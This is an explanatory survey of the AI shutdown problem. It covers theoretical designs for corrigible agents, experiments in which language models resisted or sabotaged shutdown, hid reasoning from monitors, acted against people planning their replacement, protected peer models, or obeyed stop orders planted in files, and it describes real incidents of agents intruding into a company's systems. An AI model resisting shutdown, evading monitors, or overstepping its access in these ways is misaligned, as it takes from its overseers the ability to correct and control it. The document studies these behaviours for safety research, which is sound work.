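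Hudson's example resembles the off-switch grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. With the scores from that test and a bonus of 1 for accepting shutdown, the options compare like this:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 38 | 38 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 38 | 39 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | −29 | 43 |

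The original agent refuses shutdown because accepting it on the direct route would give it a 50% chance of being stopped before it reaches the goal. The transformed agent takes the same direct route but accepts shutdown, as its designers wanted. Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until an update arrives, provided the goal assigns no value to its own survival. The transformed agent considers only its immediate score, so Nayebi's impossibility result does not apply to it, because the result assumes an agent that values later rewards.

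The method requires an agent that can really refuse updates, which is worrying if its training goes wrong. The agent must also predict accurately what would happen if it refused, even though a well-behaved agent never does. Hudson also notes that the transformation gives the agent no reason to leave the update channel intact if disabling it wouldn't lower the agent's score, so the designers must make sure that it always would. And since the score ignores the effect of updates, the agent gains nothing by repairing a broken channel.

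Hudson reports that the method worked in gridworlds where standard training produced agents that avoided updates. Describing the idea to language models in a prompt also greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting them down.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi responds to his own impossibility result by giving the agent five rewards instead of one. In order of priority, the rewards are for waiting for a person's decision, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the agent never gains by giving up waiting, truthfulness or caution for the task.

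Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points. Weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 would meet Nayebi's conditions. If the agent acts without waiting, the first reward changes from +1 to −1 and the agent loses 86 points. It could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points from truthfulness, caution and task reward combined, so it waits. The agent also loses points for turning itself off without being asked, and for doing anything that makes the switch less likely to work.

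This agent always waits if it can, no matter how poor the person's judgment is. In the off-switch game, it would wait even for an owner who makes so many mistakes that she would be better off if it acted at once. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent, since an agent can accept every correction and still do harm. To guarantee that people benefit, he has to assume that they order the agent to stop whenever they should expect to be better off with it stopped.

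The guarantees also depend on how accurately the agent has learned its five rewards. With the weights above, an error of an eighth of a point in the combined score would push Nayebi's limit on the chance of failure above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. Larger weights would widen the gaps but also magnify any mistakes in the learned safety rewards. If somebody hacks the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever violate corrigibility, although auditors can check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

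*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It treats the shutdown problem as a kind of assistance game and requires that blocking shutdown always be worse than allowing it when people want the agent to stop. The "non-Archimedean utilities" in the title are scales on which no amount of one thing can make up for the loss of another. Nayebi's weights have this property only when the task's rewards are bounded.

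### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's main concern is whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. An agent may also value doing what people ask, so he thinks defenders of the argument from instrumental goals need to say what else the agent values and how much. Until they do, he thinks the argument gives little reason to expect resistance in such cases.

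Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, doubts that self-preservation is a convergent goal. As Clark reports, Gallow considers an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds some bias towards keeping its desires and its options open, but wouldn't give better than even odds that it makes the choices that promote its survival. Clark replies that the argument for self-preservation doesn't need random desires, because any goal that takes time is harder to achieve if shutdown comes first. But he concedes that this gives the agent only an incentive and doesn't establish how strong that incentive is.

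Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to stop. In the opening example, going on was worth 10 and shutdown was worth 3. Suppose somebody urgently asks the agent to stop, and the agent takes this as a sign of a 10% chance that going on will lead to a disaster worth −100. Going on is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. The agent now prefers shutdown, and by Thornley's own theorem it would help bring it about. It would prefer shutdown at any chance of disaster above about 6%.

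The request to stop also makes tampering with the button a different act. An agent could be indifferent to tampering with a button in general and still object to doing so after someone has asked it to stop. Thornley's assumption that the agent cares only about results would then fail in the cases that matter.

One could reply, much as in the standard reply to Mitchell, that an agent can understand a warning without caring about the people the warning would protect. Thorstad anticipates this reply and answers that somebody would have to argue that agents will be that indifferent. He says Thornley's claim that developers will fail to build agents that always do what people want doesn't show this, because an agent can fall well short of that standard and still stop when somebody warns it of a catastrophe.

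Thornley has given four reasons to expect alignment training to fail, though he published them before Thorstad's paper and wasn't answering it. Developers may reward the wrong things, agents may learn the wrong lesson even when the rewards are right, nobody can yet check what an agent has learned, and an agent may begin to work against its training partway through. These reasons make it plausible that some agents will care too little about orders, but they don't establish how likely that is. Thornley offers his design only as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent and to give it a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

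Thorstad's case against Krakovna and Kramar is stronger. He asks the reader to imagine finding an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal this one either, even though the situation is new. But if every set of values that fits past experience were equally likely, the chance that they would leave the snake alone would be at most 50%. Trained AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly, so he finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible.

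Krakovna and Kramar could reply that they don't need exact equality. In the earlier example, each reward function that favours shutdown had four counterparts that didn't. If training made that function 20 times as likely as each counterpart, the chance of shutdown would rise from 20% to 20 in 24, or 83%. That is a great improvement, but a 17% chance of resistance would still be alarming in a powerful agent. The theorem doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth, because that depends on how training generalises.

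### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns how much value an agent gives up under Thornley's design. He describes a grid in which a history lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Suppose the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in the short history, and both that coin and another worth 4 in the long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 6. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 4. If the second coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent collects 102 and the neutral one averages 52. Both agents get a perfect score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare what an agent collects only with what was available in the history length it chose.

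The number of coins the agent loses can grow without limit, as Thorstad says, but with two lengths it always gets at least half of the coins it could have had. With ten lengths, it could lose 90% of them if only the longest yields any coins.

Thorstad compares the agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid. The man forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

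Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather pay than lose her windshield. Thornley argues that his agent makes no such mistake because it has no preference between a long history and a short one. This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but it doesn't help the user, who does have a preference and would want the agent to choose differently.

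Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always picked the more profitable length would have the kind of preference that leads agents to resist shutdown. Thornley's fuller answer is that agents in the real world won't choose between lengths at random, because no action makes a length certain, and will instead add up utilities across lengths, as in the investment example. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether agents trained on the grids behave this way, and whether they are useful in the ordinary sense.

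Even that rule has a drawback, because it ignores how likely each length is. Suppose the user in the investment example is about to shut the agent down, so it has only a 1% chance of reaching the next step. The agent still invests, because $3 is still more than $2, and the user gets an average of 3 cents instead of a dollar. Hudson similarly objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty, which he thinks harms corrigibility as well as performance.

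A neutral agent may also fail to keep itself running when everybody wants it to. Suppose a cleaning robot's battery lasts four hours, and a trip to the charger takes an hour but lets it finish a ten-hour day. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, the robot would be giving up an hour of cleaning to make its history longer, which a neutral agent won't do. It therefore skips the trip and cleans for four hours instead of nine. Thornley could reply that only a shutdown ordered by people should count as the end of a history. Time spent with a flat battery would then be wasted time within a long history, so the robot would have a reason to recharge.

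## Do present AI systems stop when told to?

Present AI systems mostly stop when told to, if the order is clear and they can check who sent it. Whatever obedience they have comes from ordinary training, because nobody built them to the designs of Thornley, Hudson or Nayebi. How often they fail to stop depends heavily on the wording of the order, the task it interrupts and how the experimenters count failures.

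### An interrupted maths test

Thorstad recounts a 2025 finding by Palisade Research that some leading models often resisted shutdown in order to finish a set of maths problems, after learning partway through that continuing would cause them to be shut down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected a fairly mundane explanation. The models were told to solve the problems, and some were also told to allow a shutdown, but it wasn't clear enough which instruction mattered more.

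The DeepMind team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model went straight ahead with the shutdown |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions put allowing the shutdown above everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
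| Original instructions, but the order comes after the model has finished | 100% |

A run counted as a failure if the model did anything else before complying, even if it only looked around, so the 93% of runs that failed may include some in which the model didn't sabotage the shutdown. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the explicit priority.

Besides changing the order of priority, the explicit version explained how to let the shutdown happen, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by no longer responding at all. This clarification may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

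Gemini's written reasoning suggested that some failures may also have come from confusion about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This question appeared in the reasoning for a third of the failed runs without advance warning and 89% of those with a warning. The team compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the voice is part of the puzzle.

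Thorstad says the threat of replacement gave the models a reason for the shutdown. The DeepMind team had meant the threat to provoke any survival instinct the models might have, and found none. But 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team accepted that resistance might return in a modified test.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, and some resistance remained. In the DeepMind team's test, Palisade's wording also worked less well than the team's own. Both results are evidence against a strong, general drive to survive, because a few sentences shouldn't make so much difference to a model that has one. But this sensitivity to wording also makes it harder to write instructions that work reliably.

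### Is it only ambiguity?

One critic replied that the argument from instrumental goals predicts these results. On this view, a model with a job to finish has a reason to avoid shutdown, but it also gives weight to explicit instructions, so a strong enough instruction outweighs that reason.

A penalty of more than 2 points stops the cleaning robot from tampering with its switch, even though it would still clean for longer if it tampered. Similarly, Gemini may still have had a reason to resist shutdown, but the explicit priority outweighed it.

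One of the DeepMind researchers accepted that the model might have reasoned like this about the maths problems, but distinguished this from a general tendency to self-preservation that a model acquires in training and brings to every task. The maths test gave no real evidence of such a tendency. A model that adopts whatever goal people give it can be a dangerous tool, but the researcher was more worried about a model with lasting goals of its own.

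The critic thought the distinction mattered much less. If nearly every task gives a model some reason to avoid shutdown, the model can work out that reason again each time. It would then resist in many situations without carrying any goal from one to the next.

They disagreed mainly about how far instructions can control a model. The researcher thought that if people can set a model's goals in plain language, they can also give it an overriding rule, such as never doing anything its makers would disapprove of if they fully understood it. The critic expected each rule to fix only the behaviour it covers. An instruction about shutdown may fix how the model behaves at shutdown, but many other unwelcome actions would also help it do its job, and nobody can list them all.

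Another reader asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have been enough in the maths test. The researcher doubted it, because the situation was so odd that the model couldn't tell what the user intended. That concession helps the critic a little, because a general rule is most valuable in situations nobody foresaw, and a model is also most likely to misread what people want in those situations.

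The last row of the table counts against the explanation that the models valued their own survival, because such models should still have resisted after finishing the problems. But it doesn't settle this dispute, since a confused model and one that resists only to finish its job would both comply at that point. LeCun had made a similar point about the coffee-fetching robot, which would have no reason to resist shutdown once it had delivered the coffee.

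Other experiments have tried to rule out the assigned task as the reason models resist shutdown. In research Anthropic published in 2025, models learned from fictional company emails that somebody planned to replace them. Most acted against the people responsible, even when the experimenters gave them no explicit goal and said the replacement would have the same aims. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

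*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a contrary finding that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. The researchers attributed earlier results of this kind largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing, and the researchers said businesses almost never write prompts like that. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though differences between the models and the scenarios may explain part of the disagreement.

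### 63,000 requests to stop

Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, designed ShutdownMod to insert a stop request into any recording of an agent at work, because an agent's behavior in a single strange scenario is a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary work.

The tests used 50 recordings from each of three sources. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software, and in Terminal-Bench 2 they carry out jobs by typing commands. SWE-chat consists of real sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. With ten stopping points in each recording, six requests and seven models, there were 63,000 planned tests.

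Each request gave a different reason for stopping or a different source:

- a plain "stop now"
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production failure that required the agent's computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- the cancellation of the task
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process.

The models could also check who had sent the request. Their instructions identified the trusted operator's cryptographic key, and each genuine request carried a signature made with that key. A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a signature check and then decide. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task:

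| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These figures leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, many of which were empty or badly formatted. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek stopped in 71.5% of cases, was non-compliant in 8.5%, and gave replies of this kind in the other 20%. An operator would therefore not have got a definite stop in 28.5% of cases.

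The averages also combine requests with very different rates of non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of the production-failure requests but only 2.3% of the cancellations. Cancellation had the lowest rate of non-compliance on all three sets of tasks. This fits the idea that models resist in order to finish the job, since a cancelled job is no longer worth finishing. But the requests differ in several ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

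The timing of the request had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, and models more often explained that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle, then fell to 1.9%, partly because models less often put the task first or said it was nearly finished. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious.

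### What the models gave as their reasons

Biyani and colleagues had another AI system sort the explanations for non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22% prioritized the task. On SWE-bench, 52% gave no justification.

Some of the failures look more like mistakes than resistance. In 18.5% of the sorted responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Such responses made up nearly half of the failures after a plain "stop now". Other models treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", although the request was to stop immediately.

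These labels describe what the models wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour. A model could write "the task is nearly finished" as a plausible explanation when something else caused it to continue. It could also continue for that reason without mentioning it.

On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the order was genuine, so doubt about the sender is a poor explanation for them. That share is high because models obtained a confirmed check in 74% of all SWE-chat cases. They failed to comply about 1.1% of the time after a confirmed check and 2.0% of the time otherwise. The models chose whether to check, so the difference doesn't show that checking made them more obedient.

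Even a confirmed order was somewhat ambiguous, because the instructions listed postponing and refusing among the available replies and did not explicitly rank an order to stop above the task. Repeating ShutdownMod with the explicit priority from the DeepMind test would show how many of the remaining failures come from that omission.

### Real orders and forged ones

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmark sets with no signature and no way to check one. They report that Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Fable 5's from 0% to 23%. DeepSeek had the highest rate on SWE-bench, at 16%.

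But the definition of failure differs between the two sets of runs. Without the check, a reply that neither stops nor continues the work counts as non-compliant. In the table below, which uses the Terminal-Bench results, every reply other than a stop counts as a failure in both sets of runs. The last column comes from a separate test in which Biyani and colleagues hid an order to stop in the files and search results that an agent reads while it works. The agent should ignore this order and keep working.

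| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

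Counted this way, Qwen's failures almost double without the check, instead of quadrupling. DeepSeek stops much more reliably without it, perhaps because it had trouble with the check's more complicated reply format. The other five models still do worse without the check.

Most models that stop readily for real orders also stop readily for forged ones. An agent that can't tell who gave an order has to risk either obeying a forged one or ignoring a real one. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every real order, but anyone able to put a sentence in a file it was reading could probably have stopped it too. Fable 5 and Qwen almost never obeyed a planted order, but they ignored many real ones.

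DeepSeek did fairly well on both, so the trade-off isn't exact. Each model received only 32 planted orders, all using the wording of the overseer's emergency halt. Models obeyed that wording more than any other when the order was genuine, so planted orders with different wording might have stopped fewer models.

A signature should help with both problems, since an agent could ignore any order without a valid one. But every order in the main runs was genuine, so Biyani and colleagues haven't shown that models that can check signatures would use the check to reject a forged order.

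Wording mattered even more without the check. Models failed to comply with 31% of the budget warnings on Terminal-Bench but only 3% of the overseer's halts. Fable 5 kept going after 70% of the budget warnings. In a further test, 19 models received a plain "stop now" on SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5 never failed to stop, and most models failed no more than 10% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed 44% of the time and a small Qwen model 78%.

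### When a notice deserves obedience

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard notice that a server could show to AI agents, asking them to stay out or to stop what they are doing. In one experiment, an agent checking a server's disk space, memory and general health received a notice to halt after its first or second command. The notice appeared either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

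GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of their 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice to stop when it was in the command output. When it came as a message, they always mentioned it but still finished the health check.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice was in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. These are small samples of older models, but the difference between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

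Munirathinam counts stopping here as a success, whereas Biyani and colleagues count stopping for a planted order as a failure. The two situations look much the same to the agent, which in both cases finds an unsigned order to stop in the material it is reading. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use such a notice to manipulate an agent. Whether an agent ought to stop depends on who controls the server or the file, which the agent often can't tell from the text.

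The OpenAI models were much more likely to stay out than to stop once they had started. When a notice on entry forbade automated access, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini turned back in 35 of 40 trials. Munirathinam suggests that an agent gives up less by turning back before it has started. The notices also differed in wording and placement, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

In an earlier test, all five GPT-4o runs turned back at the server's notice. When the instructions said the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four runs out of five. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned back in both of its runs even with that authorisation, because it gave more weight to the notice. Claude Code's response is safer if the claim of permission is false, but less useful to an honest owner.

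Munirathinam also tried having the program that runs the agent halt it as soon as the notice appeared. This worked in all 120 trials, as designed. When the six models made the decision themselves, they stopped in only 28 of 120 trials, and 20 of those were Gemini's. But the program looks only for a standard line of text, so a forged notice would presumably halt the agent just as reliably.

### Shutting down another model

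Several 2026 studies examined whether a model would carry out a task that led to another model's shutdown. Kahn describes an experiment by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which a model at a fictional company had to assess another model or manage its files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown.

All seven models interfered at significant rates, although nobody had asked them to protect the other model. Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7% of trials in one scenario, where it had previously worked well with the other model. The models interfered less when the other model had been uncooperative, but still did so.

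Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly instead. It refused tasks that would shut down its peer, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. It still failed to follow instructions, but an operator can at least see an open refusal and give the job to somebody else.

Neither explanation of the maths test accounts for these results very well. Protecting the other model didn't help with the assigned job, and often meant doing it badly. According to Dawn Song, who led the research, the prompts also didn't stress the task's importance. Her team suggested that the cause might be role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, or a real preference for preservation. Song said the researchers didn't know which was right.

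Models also treated their own shutdown differently when they knew of a peer. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its shutdown 31% of the time on average when it knew of a peer, and 1% of the time when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". That sounds a lot like a character in a story, which supports the explanation that models resist shutdown because they are playing a role, though they still resist it.

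In a larger study in September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models and found that agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments, according to Financial Express. Sabotage was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents were involved.

The effect of reversibility may be a clue to the cause, but it doesn't settle the question. A model with an overly broad idea of harm would object more to a permanent shutdown than to a temporary one, but so would a model that preferred to keep its peers running.

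Telling the agents not to interfere reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it. The results give companies a reason to be cautious about letting one AI agent decide whether to stop another. However, the study took place in controlled environments, and it doesn't show that current systems would resist a real shutdown or could prevent people from carrying one out.

### Artificial tests

Experiments in late 2026 found similar effects of wording. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

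Another Beijing group, Concordia AI, tested the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. Concordia found that the model resisted shutdown in some cases but had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. The August version was substantially safer overall than the April version. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation and promised not to change or block the results.

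Fangcun warned that its model often seemed to recognise the test, which could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or it might resist, like Gemini in the maths test, because it takes the shutdown for a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

To measure how obvious their tests were, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark recordings scored above 0.9 even before the request to stop appeared. The SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it. But the two models tended to overestimate, since their estimates averaged 0.81 on a separate collection of transcripts from real use.

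By that standard, the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as real use. But the judges' scores don't measure what the tested models detected. A model could also behave differently in a live system, where its commands have effects. In ShutdownMod, the controller blocked all further work, and a model's choice to stop was only a statement in the required format.

None of these experiments showed a model resisting an order to stop while it was doing serious harm. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models tested, Grok 4. He therefore thinks the study gives little support to predictions about catastrophes.

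The experiments don't show that a model would stop in such a case either. Little is at stake when a model obeys an order to stop working on a software bug. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given to the models in their instructions, so their results don't cover goals that a model might have picked up in training.

Their test also begins when the order arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues suggest giving agents some influence over whether the order comes, and testing models that researchers have trained to have bad goals. These changes would bring the test closer to the case Bostrom described, in which an agent behaves well as long as its makers can still correct it.

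## Can a deployed AI system be stopped in practice?

Even an agent that obeyed every shutdown order could be hard to stop, because somebody has to decide to give the order and get it to every machine the agent runs on. A developer can turn off a model on its own servers within hours, but nobody has a credible plan for stopping a dangerous system that has spread around the world.

Reporters put the question to researchers in September 2026, as calls to slow AI development grew louder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that companies were already building emergency brakes, but that researchers didn't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the think tank RAND, who considers a cutoff switch for a single site "probably technically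 trivial" and a worldwide one almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg, director of a Berkeley AI research centre, told Hall that a factory can have one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI this is more of an aspiration. The Indian Express (2026) reported that most experts think AI kill switches impractical, though it cited no survey. Much of this disagreement disappears when people specify which system they want to stop.

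### A model on its developer's own servers

A model is easiest to stop when it runs only on machines its developer controls, because the developer can cut the power, the network connection or the customers' access. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer scientist Hussein Abbass calls an emergency shutdown of such a centralised system "theoretically and practically possible." The main drawback is that every customer loses the service at once, including the great majority who were not misusing it.

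Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a stop of this kind. Perez explains that the two were versions of the same model. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

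The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it announced the same day that it was cutting off everyone. The cyber-defenders lost their model too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic could have obeyed the order by cutting off far fewer people.

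The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether anyone should have stopped the models. The government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that the technique was narrow. It also said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find too. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that almost no company could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to all of them.

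Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But the government never published its directive or stated the legal basis for it, which makes its case hard to assess. Anthropic restored access after training a new filter to block the technique, which suggests the weakness was real but doesn't show how dangerous it was. The dispute was about what people might do with the models, and neither model was trying to stay on, so the episode doesn't show whether a model that resisted shutdown could be stopped.

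### An agent with access to other companies' systems

An agent that works across several companies has several partial off-switches. The model's provider can refuse its requests, a cloud company can close the account it runs on, and any business it connects to can revoke its passwords.

Cutting off the model may do little to stop an AI agent. The law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that the program around a model, which engineers call the harness, may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere. If one company's model stops responding, the harness can send the same requests to another company's. Nguyen concludes that the only guaranteed kill switch is to shut down the whole Internet. That seems too pessimistic for most agents, because a harness without passwords or money can't do much, whichever model it uses. But he is right that no single provider can be sure of stopping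 it.

Hugging Face had to use one of these partial switches in July 2026, against AI agents it couldn't identify. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that an autonomous system of agents broke into part of the company's infrastructure and moved through it over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected signs of a break-in among the daily security alerts. Staff then closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

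They could do this without knowing who was responsible, and they needed nobody's permission because the systems were their own. Detection was harder. The intruders left more than 17,000 recorded events, which Hugging Face used AI to analyse in hours instead of days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

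Perez reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had dealt with it. OpenAI published its account on July 21, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could turn them off, and for several days OpenAI didn't know it needed to. An opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), says the agents also targeted a customer of another AI company and went unchecked on the Internet for four days. The piece promotes Lieu's own bill, so its wording deserves some caution. But the other target shows the limit of each victim defending only itself.

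In RAND's crisis exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could settle on an international response. A government can't shut down the source of an attack without that information, although a company can still secure its own systems.

A company's right to keep a program out can also be unclear when nobody has broken in. Perez describes how LinkedIn blocked software that the data company hiQ used to copy information from its site, and how hiQ got a court order against the block. More than five years passed before a court upheld LinkedIn's restrictions, on the basis of a contract. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this one.

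Businesses that connect an agent to their systems may not know how to stop it. A review of 30 deployed agents, which Perez cites, found that their developers disclosed almost nothing about how the agents could be overseen or stopped. An agent may also shut down for someone who has no authority over it. In one case, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent deleted its files, handed over its administrative privileges and shut itself down at his request.

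### A model with many copies

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. They can withdraw the download, but they can't control the copies people already have. Anyone running a copy can switch off only that copy. Thierry Poibeau of the French research agency CNRS told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that nobody controls AI as a whole.

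Hugging Face benefited in July because no provider could refuse to let it use GLM-5.2 or withdraw the model halfway through the investigation. An off-switch that worked on every copy of GLM-5.2 would also have worked on the copy Hugging Face was using.

The danger is greater if a system makes copies of itself. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, gave AFP the example of someone using AI to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. People would have to stop every copy at the same time, "device by device by device", because any copy they missed could start spreading again.

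Nitzberg proposes building the control into the chips. Each chip in a data centre would stop working unless it received a permission signal every minute. This resembles the railway brakes that came on automatically when the connection along the train broke. The advantage is that nobody has to find the copies of an AI system, because they stop unless somebody keeps sending the signal.

The idea would not affect chips already in use, and The Indian Express reports that redesigning chips could take years. It also warns that hackers could take over a kill switch. Anyone who gained control of Nitzberg's signal, or a government that controlled it legitimately, could turn off many computers that were working properly. A broken network connection might accidentally do the same.

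Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice, about an AI that had spread worldwide and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. He examines three options that might have global reach, and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

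15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Even then, the computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the strength of the field tenfold. But the power grid outside, which people need at least as much as the AI does, could suffer serious damage. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

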